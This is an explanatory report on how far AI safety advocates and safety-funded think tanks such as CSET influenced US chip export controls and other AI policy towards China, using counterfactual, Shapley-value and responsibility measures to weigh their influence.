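# How much AI safety advocates changed US national-security policy on AI

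## The advocates, the policies and the accusation

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose main stated reason for working on AI policy is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Since 2019 some of them have worked close to the officials who make US national-security policy. In that period the US government restricted the sale of AI chips to China, told American developers to report their largest training runs, and received a proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Critics say the advocates drove these policies and so helped start a confrontation with China. Others think the government would have adopted the same policies without them.

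### The advocates

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, supplied much of the early money for AI safety work. The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began funding AI safety in 2015.

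In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Most of the founding team came from government and security work. Open Philanthropy's grant write-up, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former military appeals judge and a former Pentagon cyber official, alongside Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. The director, Jason Matheny, had both run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and studied existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) at Oxford.

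RAND is relevant here because of Matheny. It is a large research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI safety. According to a biography from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023), Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security before becoming RAND's president in July 2022. RAND, like CSET, took money from Open Philanthropy.

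The Horizon Fellowship did too. It pays for people with technical knowledge to work in Washington. A careers notice, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks among the placements. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* describes a similar, earlier scheme that Open Philanthropy ran for AI and biosecurity policy. In this report, a safety-linked official is a government official who earlier worked at, or took funding from, an organisation with safety-motivated donors. The term does not describe the official's own motives.

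The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) often appears in the same lists, but it was not a safety organisation. Congress created it in 2018, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Matheny was a member. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it as "stacked with industry insiders". Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), complains that nobody from the semiconductor industry sat on it. Both are right, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had people on the commission and the chipmakers had none.

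Some individuals are harder to classify. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on safety at OpenAI, but his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. He then started a hedge fund based on the same thesis. The fund had collapsed by August 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic is also hard to classify. Researchers alarmed by the pace at OpenAI founded the company, and Amodei has pressed for tighter chip controls, but Anthropic also sells AI and competes with Chinese developers.

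### How export controls work, and why they fall on chips

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technologies abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and handles the licences, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of August 2018. The Bureau can approve an application, refuse it, or announce in advance that it expects to refuse nearly all applications of a given kind. A control is therefore not quite a ban, and an administration can loosen or tighten it considerably just by changing how it treats applications.

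Some export controls target particular customers. The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to sell to them. A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended this change within two months. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

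The other way is to target the product with a performance threshold. Sellers need a licence for chips above the threshold but usually not for chips below it, so manufacturers design chips to stay below it. Baums recounts that after the October 2022 controls, Nvidia lowered the rate at which its top AI chips exchange data and kept selling to China. A year later the Bureau dropped the data-rate criterion to cover the new chips, and within about a month the press was reporting another Nvidia line that complied with the revised rule.

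The Bureau now measures chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The newest rule applies this measure to whole data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of this measure to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.

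US export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and nearly every chip factory uses some American software or equipment. Farrell and Newman (2023), in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, quote Kevin Wolf, who ran the export-control system from 2010 to 2017, as saying that every such chip "on the planet" now falls under US controls. The controls' reach also has critics inside the security establishment. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, objects that they affect any buyer in China, including commercial users who pose no threat.

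The policies targeted chips because chips supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Ben Buchanan, a CSET fellow who later advised the White House, called data, algorithms and compute, the three things needed to build an AI system, the "AI triad" and ranked compute first, according to *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (Davis, 2025). Compute is also the easiest of the three for a government to restrict, because chips are physical objects and only a handful of companies can make the best ones or the machines that print them, while data and algorithms are easily copied across borders. Restricting compute may not be enough, however. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which by Davis's account matched or beat American rivals on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. Davis concludes that Buchanan and his colleagues "bet on the wrong horse".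 Some people at CSET answered that R1 had itself depended on a dwindling stock of American chips.

### The policies at issue

Three policies are in dispute. The first is the chip export controls, which began in their present form in October 2022. The second is a looser group of compute restrictions, which are rules that apply to large amounts of computing power wherever the chips are. The main early example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. The third, the AGI Manhattan Project, is a proposal for the US government to back a crash programme to build AGI before China does.

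Hawkish AI policy means policy to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, either by restricting China or by accelerating the United States. The chip controls and the Manhattan Project clearly fit this definition. The reporting rule fits less well because it burdened American companies. A critic who blames safety advocates for all three is therefore making two different complaints, one about hawkish policy and one about burdens on American companies.

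| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act becomes law, in the same defence bill that creates NSCAI |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy funds the launch of CSET |
| May 2019 | The Commerce Department puts the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List |
| December 2020 | The Commerce Department adds SMIC, China's leading chipmaker |
| March 2021 | NSCAI gives its final report and calls for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
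| July 2022 | Matheny becomes head of RAND |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | The administration tightens the chip controls; Biden signs the AI executive order |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" |
| November 2024 | The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends an AGI Manhattan Project |
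| January 2025 | The outgoing administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips; President Trump revokes the 2023 order on his first day |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Trump drops a block on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to consider some stronger chips for China case by case |
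| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to chips and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule |

### The accusation

Jacob Davis first made the accusation in May 2023, in the socialist magazine Jacobin. He directed it at "longtermists", who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, a view with a large following in EA. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* cites public documents as evidence that longtermists were "key players" in Biden's decision to restrict chip exports, which many commentators had attributed to ordinary protectionists and China hawks. The article ends with the weaker claim that if longtermists did not produce the policy, they at least heartily approved of it.

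In February 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* made the accusation without the first article's caution, claiming that the October 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. It pointed out that CSET staff and alumni had written in favour of using export controls to slow Chinese AI, and that some of them then held White House posts "ideally situated to dictate" what the rule contained. This is good evidence that they had the opportunity to shape the rule, and other reporting supports it. Transformer cites a WIRED investigation that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, and it names Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. But having the opportunity to write the rule doesn't prove that they wrote it, let alone that they changed what the government would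 otherwise have done.

There is also some doubt about whom the charge covers. Davis counted Schmidt among the longtermists. In an EA discussion of the article, also titled *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, one participant agreed because Schmidt had spoken publicly about existential risk from AI. Another replied that this was a logical error, because even if most longtermists worry about AI, not everyone who worries about AI is a longtermist. In this second participant's view, Schmidt thinks of AI much as an earlier generation thought of the atom bomb, as a dangerous thing that America had better build first. The classification affects how much influence the advocates can be credited with. If Schmidt is an advocate, his commission's recommendations count as the advocates' work, but if he is a hawk, they are evidence that the hawks needed no prompting.

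### The two usual replies

Defenders of the advocates argue, first, that the hawks would have pursued the same policies anyway. The timing partly supports this. Transformer traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, two years before CSET opened, when China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead, and defence contractors soon began making similar arguments about China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the China specialist Samm Sacks told the magazine. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which has an interest in industry being blamed. However, the magazine discloses this funding and still names CSET and RAND among the bodies that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

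The reply explains the form of the policy less well. A government set on confronting China in 2022 could have used tariffs, investment bans or a longer Entity List, and general hostility does not explain why it regulated the rate at which processors exchange data.

The other reply is that the controls make the world safer. If Chinese developers are short of compute, fewer laboratories can reach the most dangerous systems, and the leading American ones have more time to be careful. Restricting China also does not directly speed up American AI. One participant in the EA discussion rejected most of Davis's article but accepted that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls. The participant thought that whether this looked good or bad in advance "probably depends on one's views on AI x-risk", and found the increase in tension with China "fairly concerning".

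The two replies are in tension, because if the hawks would have acted anyway, the advocates avoid most of the blame but also can't take credit for any safety the controls provided.

### Motive, presence and influence

Much of the argument over Davis's articles runs together why people acted, where they worked and what difference they made.

Open Philanthropy's stated motive for funding CSET fits poorly with the accusation. When it explained its grant in 2019, it wrote that security policymakers were "often overly focused on technological superiority", and that single-minded pursuit of superiority could make accidents and arms races more likely. Its stated aim was to restrain that pursuit, yet CSET researchers went on to publish the case for chip controls. They may have thought the two aims compatible, or may never have shared the funder's worry. They also didn't all agree. Davis himself quotes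 a CSET analyst, Jack Corrigan, who warned in December 2024 against relying entirely on compute. A donor's stated purpose is weak evidence of what the people it funds will argue for, and even weaker evidence of what the government will do with their arguments.

The advocates' presence in government is easier to establish, because there are records of who held which job. Matheny worked in the White House until shortly before the October 2022 rule, and colleagues from CSET were there when it came out. But a policy can also lead to the hiring. A national security adviser who has already decided to restrict China's chip supply will look for staff who know how to do it, and in 2021 many of those people had worked at CSET.

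Influence is the difference a person or organisation made to the outcome. It doesn't require a government post or an interest in safety. The reversal of the ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China is one of the clearest examples. The Trump administration had blocked the sales, but Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied the president and persuaded him to lift the block. Huang held no office and had an obvious commercial motive. Influence can also be partial. Lawfare noted that commentators on the October 2022 controls had discussed their scope at length but said much less about why they came when they did. An adviser who brought the rule forward by a year, or moved a threshold, would have had influence even if some version of the rule was inevitable.

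The official authorship of a policy seldom settles who influenced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, but it does not identify the people, inside or outside government, who persuaded them that the rule was needed.

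## Ways to measure influence when many causes push the same way

To ask how much the advocates changed US policy is to compare two histories: the one that happened, and one in which the same government faced the same China without them. Counterfactual influence is the difference between the two. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, an essay on how to assign credit for charitable work, writes it as a subtraction:

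influence of an actor = value of the world with the actor − value of the world without the actor

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the actor, so part of the subtraction is always an estimate. Less obviously, subtraction also gives strange results when several actors want the same thing, as they often do in Washington. Game theorists and computer scientists have proposed other measures for such cases, which can give different results for the same facts.

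### Whether, when, how strict and in what form

An adviser can change whether and when a government adopts a policy, how strict the policy is and how it is designed. People who say the chip controls would have happened anyway usually mean only that the government would have adopted some controls.

Advocates' influence on whether a policy happens is the amount by which they change its probability. The philosopher David Lewis held that one event can cause another by making it much more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with a bomb that has a dial for the chance of an explosion. If someone turns the dial up and the bomb goes off, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb could have exploded on the low setting too. Similarly, if the controls had a 60% chance of being adopted without the advocates and 90% with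 them, the advocates added 30 percentage points. Their contribution is still 30 points, even though the controls were adopted.

Influence on timing can be counted in months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule has been in force for 60 months. Without the advocates, there is a 70% chance that the government would have issued it 18 months later and a 30% chance that it would not have issued it at all. The expected number of months due to the advocates is

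0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 60 = 12.6 + 18 = 30.6 months

This is about half the period, and most of it comes from the less likely possibility, that the rule would never have come. Someone certain that the rule would have come 18 months later would still credit the advocates with 18 months. The "anyway" argument can therefore be right that the policy would have happened, and the advocates can still have had a good deal of influence on when it happened. The result also depends on the length of the period. Over 120 months, the same beliefs give 48.6 months, because a rule that never comes is missing for the whole period, while a late one is still only 18 months late.

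Measuring a rule's strictness requires a scale. A single chip threshold provides one, but a rule also has exemptions, a list of countries and a licensing policy, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each. Design is even harder to measure, because there is no sensible way to put a number on the difference between a tariff and a cap on processing power.

Estimates of influence also depend on which activity one imagines removing, and from what date. If CSET had published one fewer paper, the October 2022 rule would probably have looked much the same. If Open Philanthropy had never funded CSET, some of the same analysts might have done similar work elsewhere. A world where nobody had ever funded AI safety work would differ from the real one in so many ways that estimates of its chip policy are little more than guesses.

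Lewis held history fixed until just before the imagined change. Suppose that a president's decision to confront China led both to the hiring of CSET staff and to the chip controls. The decision came before the hiring, so it still happens in the imagined case where the White House did not hire them, and the controls may well follow. Lewis excluded the inference that without the hiring, the president must have cared less about China and so there would have been no controls. He called this kind of reasoning backtracking.

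### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Overdetermination means that several causes were each enough, or nearly enough, to produce the outcome. Sempere's example is Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so subtraction gives each of them an influence of zero. If hawks and safety advocates could each have persuaded the White House on their own, subtraction would also give both groups zero.

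Pre-emption is slightly different because one cause produces the outcome and, by doing so, stops another that was ready to produce it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other, seeing this, does not. The dictator would have died without the first assassin, yet the first assassin clearly caused the death and the second did not. Lewis explained this by following the chain of events. By the time the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has stood down, so the death depends on that bullet. This explanation fails when both assassins fire at once and both shots hit, and Lewis thought our judgements about those cases were too unclear to test a theory.

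In policymaking, pre-emption might mean that a safety-linked official drafts a chip rule, so a hawkish colleague who had meant to draft one works on something else. The official caused the rule that exists, and the documents will show it, but may have had no influence on whether there was a rule at all. "They wrote it" and "it would have happened anyway" can therefore both be true, although people on the two sides of the argument over the chip controls tend to treat either claim as disproving the other.

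Pre-emption also leaves less evidence than overdetermination. When two groups press for the same rule at the same time, both produce memos and meetings. When one group acts first, a hawk who would have proposed the same rule has no need to draft it, so the lack of a rival proposal in the files is only weak evidence that nobody else would have made one.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a way to divide an outcome among the actors who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has become a central concept in the theory of cooperative games. The idea is to imagine the actors joining one at a time, give each actor whatever the outcome gains when that actor joins, and average the results over every possible order. As a formula:

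credit of actor i = Σ [t! × (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

Here n is the number of actors, T is any group of actors that does not include i, t is the size of T, and v(T) is what that group would achieve alone. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of T come before i.

In an invented example, White House leaders (L), hawks (H) and safety advocates (S) all favour a chip policy whose strength can range from 0 to 100. Leaders and hawks alone would produce a policy of strength 80, leaders and advocates alone would produce 50, and all three together would produce 100. Every other combination would produce 0, because only the leaders can issue a rule and they don't act unprompted.

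Subtraction credits the leaders with 100, since there is no policy without them. It credits the hawks with 50 (100 − 50) and the advocates with 20 (100 − 80). These figures add up to 170, for a policy whose strength is only 100. The Shapley calculation goes through the six orders:

| Order of joining | L adds | H adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, H, S | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| L, S, H | 0 | 50 | 50 |
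| H, L, S | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| H, S, L | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| S, L, H | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| S, H, L | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 30 | 15 |

The averages add up to 100. The advocates' 15 measures something different from their 20, and is not just the 20 scaled down to fit that total. The leaders could have reached a strength of 50 with either group. The next 30 points needed the hawks, and the last 20 needed all three actors. The advocates' Shapley credit is a sixth of the first 50 points (8.3), none of the next 30, and a third of the last 20 (6.7). More than half of that credit is therefore for a part of the policy that the hawks would have secured without the advocates.

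If the hawks alone could have got the full 100 from the leaders, removing the advocates would change nothing, but the advocates would still get a credit of 8.3. This is because the example assumes that they could have persuaded the leaders if there had been no hawks. That is a large assumption for the real chip controls, since nobody has seen the White House make China policy without hawks.

The formula is attractive because it is the only one that meets three simple requirements, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists in *Shapley value*. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the total, with nothing for actors who never add anything. Symmetry requires equal credit for actors who play the same part. Linearity requires that if two outcomes are added together, so are the credits for them, which justifies splitting the policy into layers as above. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the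 Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that linearity can be replaced by a monotonicity condition, roughly that an actor who starts to add more to every group should not lose credit.

### Who counts as one player

None of these requirements determines who the actors are. In a simpler case, the leaders will adopt a policy if either the advocates or the hawks support it. The advocates make the difference only if the leaders have already joined and the hawks have not. This happens in one of the six possible orders of joining, so the advocates get 1/6 of the credit. The hawks also get 1/6, and the leaders get 2/3.

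If the hawks are counted as two groups, perhaps one in Congress and one in the Pentagon, each able to replace the other, the advocates' credit falls to 1/12 even though they have done nothing differently. There are now 24 joining orders, and the advocates make the difference only in the two where the leaders come first and the advocates second. The two hawk groups also get 1/12 each, so the hawks' combined share stays at 1/6, while the leaders' share rises to 3/4.

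Merging groups also changes the result. If hawks and advocates count as a single China lobby, that lobby gets 1/2, although as separate groups they got 1/3 between them. In a sequel, *Shapley values II* (2020), Sempere says it is reasonable to demand that a group's credit equal the sum of its members' credits, and concedes that Shapley values do not meet this demand.

The effect can be large. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people whose government vaccinates 30% of them, and a charity whose reminders raise the figure to 35%. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one actor, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. He also tries the method on Open Philanthropy, in a made-up world of 500 projects. Open Philanthropy gets about 8% of the credit if it can fund half the projects and ten smaller foundations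 can fund 20 each, but half the credit if it can fund 450 projects and has no rivals.

Subtraction is less sensitive than Shapley credit to how one groups the other actors. In the example with policy strengths, splitting the hawks into two interchangeable groups lowers the advocates' Shapley credit from 15 to 12.5 but leaves their counterfactual influence at 20. However, subtraction is very sensitive to how one groups the advocates. If two safety organisations could each have done the other's work, each has a counterfactual influence of zero, while the two together still have 20. Estimates for CSET alone, RAND alone and everything that safety-motivated donors paid for therefore measure different things, and adding the estimates for single organisations will not give the total.

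Counting Eric Schmidt and his commission as safety advocates rather than hawks would also change how much credit each group gets, because it changes what each group could have achieved alone.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a different question: how close did an actor come to being decisive? They define an actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

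1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that actor. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter was decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one more switch mattered, so k is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6. An actor who was not a cause at all has a responsibility of 0.

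When the leaders need any one other group, they have a responsibility of 1, because there is no policy without them. The advocates have 1/2, because it takes one change, the absence of the hawks, to make them decisive. The hawks have 1/2 for the same reason. These numbers are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. Splitting the hawks into two groups lowers the advocates' responsibility from 1/2 to 1/3, a smaller proportional fall than the Shapley value's drop from 1/6 to 1/12.

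Because the measure applies to outcomes that either happen or don't, a graded policy first has to become a yes-or-no question. In the earlier example there are several ways to ask it:

| Outcome | L | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy of strength 50 or more | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A policy of strength 80 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A policy of strength 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The advocates are half responsible for the existence of some controls, not responsible for the controls being fairly strong, and fully responsible for the controls being as strong as they were. All three answers describe the same events, so a critic and a defender who argue about whether safety advocates were "responsible for the chip controls" may be thinking of different rows of this table.

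Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility handles pre-emption better than Shapley values do. They consider two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a model that represents which rock hit, Billy's responsibility is 0 and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on which alternative situations one allows. Shapley values, which Sempere uses, can give credit to a cause that never acted. He writes that if another organisation would have taken the place of the Iodine Global Network, a charity that works on iodised salt, the charity's Shapley value would be half its impact. The other half would go to the organisation that did nothing.

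Degree of responsibility has defects of its own. Chockler and Halpern point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and each member of the majority in a 100–99 election all get a responsibility of 1, though most people would think the sole voter more responsible. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014), a later review, calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and gives a case in which the result depends on how one describes the actors. One voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, the smaller voter was not a cause and has a responsibility of 0. If they may split their votes, the smaller voter has a responsibility of 1/2, because 3 votes would decide the election if the larger voter split 4–4. The smaller voter would still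 have 1/2 if they controlled 1 vote and the larger voter controlled 1,000.

Modeling a government department involves a similar choice. A model that treats the department as one bloc may give an outside adviser no responsibility, while one that treats it as a collection of officials who could have disagreed gives the adviser some. Halpern does not consider this dependence on the model a flaw, because he thinks the argument should be about how well the model describes the world. He and Chockler also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what an actor could have expected, but whether anyone deserves moral blame is a separate question.

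### The argument over Shapley values

Sempere's main argument for Shapley values is that people who maximise their own counterfactual influence can choose a worse result. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. Each can claim all 15 units for the joint project, because it would fail without either donor's money, but only 10 for a separate project. Maximising counterfactual influence therefore leads them to the joint project, even though the separate projects do 20 units of good in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising those leads to the better result.

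Sempere makes a similar argument about harm. Suppose ten people copy and release a dangerous AI model, and one release is enough to do all the damage. Each person can truthfully say that their release made no difference. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage. An advocacy group could use the same excuse for a harmful policy that several other groups promoted, but if every group could use it, no group would count as having had any part in the policy.

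Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* extends the argument to cooperation. It imagines three teams that each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%, so each team's counterfactual value is 12.5% of the value of a vaccine. These values add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If funders judged each team by its 12.5%, they might fund none of them. Each team's Shapley value is about 29%, and the three add up to the full 87.5%. Manheim thinks that funders who count only their counterfactual influence come to see other funders as rivals, or as sources of money to redirect, rather than as partners.

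One reader replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others are still deciding, the calculation should include their chance of taking part, which changes the figure. On this view, the bad estimates Manheim found are not a reason to replace the counterfactual as a measure.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more general objection to Sempere's essay. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the expensive project. Alice can complete it, which produces 15 units, or fund a cheap one, which produces 10 and wastes Bob's money. She should complete it, but simply comparing Shapley values would lead her to fund the cheap one, because her value is 10 for that project and 7.5 for the expensive one. Ord's solution, which Manheim accepts, is to use Shapley values only while the other actors' decisions are still "live" and to treat settled decisions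 as background. Once only Alice has a decision left to make, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual influence.

Manheim answered that a large funder is seldom in Alice's position, since other funders watch what it does and adjust their own spending the following year. This is true, but a careful counterfactual can include those reactions. Later in the same discussion he conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for deciding what to fund. He had earlier called them "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation. *Shapley values an introductory example*, a post on the EA Forum, takes the more cautious view that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct. The uniqueness theorem supports this view, since it shows only that anyone who accepts the requirements, and has already settled who the actors are, must accept the formula.

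Assigning credit and making decisions therefore call for different measures. A donor deciding whether to fund another think tank needs to know what the money would change, and a share of the credit for something that would have happened anyway is no reason to give. A historian of the chip controls may reasonably want shares of credit that add up to the whole. The dispute about the advocates is mostly about what would have happened without them, so subtraction is the more suitable measure. Shapley values are still a useful check, because they can credit a group even when the others would have produced the same policy without it.

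*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises another habit, "myopic marginalism", which is predicting the effect of the next dollar from the effect of the last one. This works for mosquito nets, where each net does about as much good as the one before. It fails when benefits are "lumpy", arriving all at once after a threshold. For example, a farmer wants to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing, so a farmer who judged by the last result would never hire a second. The paper also cites footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up.

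Government rules also change in jumps rather than gradually. Nine briefings may change nothing and a tenth may persuade the official who matters, but the tenth would probably have failed without the other nine. An evaluator would misjudge the work by giving all the credit to the people at the tenth briefing, or by stopping after the ninth and concluding that the work was useless.

Côté and Steuwer regard the Shapley value as the right solution for such cases in principle, but argue that nobody can calculate it in practice because it requires knowing what every possible group would have achieved, including groups that never existed. They acknowledge that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some options over others.

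Their objection applies directly to the chip controls. Calculating the advocates' Shapley value in the three-actor example requires knowing what the leaders would have done with only the hawks and with only the advocates. Subtraction requires only the first estimate, but is very sensitive to it. If the leaders and hawks would have reached 95 without the advocates, instead of 80, the advocates' counterfactual influence falls from 20 to 5. If they would have reached only 40, it rises to 60. Between those two cases, the Shapley value changes much less, from 10 to about 28, largely because it also counts what the advocates could have done without the hawks. The best evidence of what leaders and hawks would have done without the advocates is what they did before safety-linked officials took office.

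## US chip restrictions before safety-linked officials took office

The Trump administration took five major steps against China's chip industry between 2018 and 2020. According to The Wire China, analysts from CSET did not join the White House until 2021, so these steps are the best available record of hawks acting without them. None of the reasons officials gave for the steps involved AGI.

| Date | Action | Legal tool | Stated reason |
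|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Restricts sales to the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua | Entity List | Threat to the American companies that supply memory chips for military systems |
| 2018–2019 | Presses the Netherlands to block a sale of ASML's most advanced machine | None (diplomacy) | Shared security interests |
| May 2019 | Restricts sales to Huawei | Entity List | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran |
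| May and August 2020 | Restricts foreign factories from supplying Huawei with chips made with US technology | Foreign direct product rule | Huawei's efforts to get round its listing |
| December 2020 | Restricts sales to SMIC | Entity List | Ties to the Chinese military |

### From Fujian Jinhua to SMIC

Fujian Jinhua had nearly finished building a large memory-chip operation when the Commerce Department listed it on 30 October 2018. The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) argued that the extra output would threaten the "long term economic viability" of American suppliers whose chips go into military systems. This argument is as much commercial as military. DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* (2018) mentions allegations that the company had stolen technology from Micron, an American competitor.

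According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's legal notice *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which companies are on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so adding companies is easier than removing them, regardless of who is in office.

The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Its extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest circuits. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one of these machines, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, US officials looked for a legal way to stop the sale but found none. They could require a licence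 if American components made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but a Commerce Department audit found that the share was lower.

US officials instead tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling the technology to China. Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister in June 2019. When the prime minister visited the White House that July, he received an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused at the end of June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. US hawks have pressed for limits on ASML's sales ever since. In April 2026, the Republican chair of the House China committee urged the State Department to curb ASML's sales of older machines, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales,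 House China Chair Warns* (2026).

Huawei's addition to the US Entity List took effect on 16 May 2019. The official justification, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), was a 13-count federal indictment rather than anything to do with chips. The indictment included charges that Huawei had supplied Iran in breach of US sanctions. The Bureau also listed 68 of Huawei's foreign affiliates and said it would review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

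The listing worked badly. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that it was a "humbling experience" for the administration, because suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. Huawei also kept designing its own chips and paying foreign factories to make them.

On 15 May 2020 Commerce responded by expanding the foreign direct product rule. The law-firm alert *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions* explains that the rule had previously covered only a small set of sensitive goods, because both the American technology and the foreign product had to be under national-security controls. The new version covered chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using certain American equipment. Commerce took care to present this as a small change, using the words "narrowly and strategically" in *Commerce Addresses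 Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*.

The May rule still let Huawei buy chips that other companies had designed. Three months later Commerce closed that gap and listed another 38 Huawei affiliates, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. In fifteen months the government had gone from an ordinary listing to claiming authority over chip factories around the world, mostly because each measure had failed to do what officials wanted. This is good evidence for the "anyway" argument, because the gaps gave the government a reason to extend its controls that didn't depend on anybody's theory of AI.

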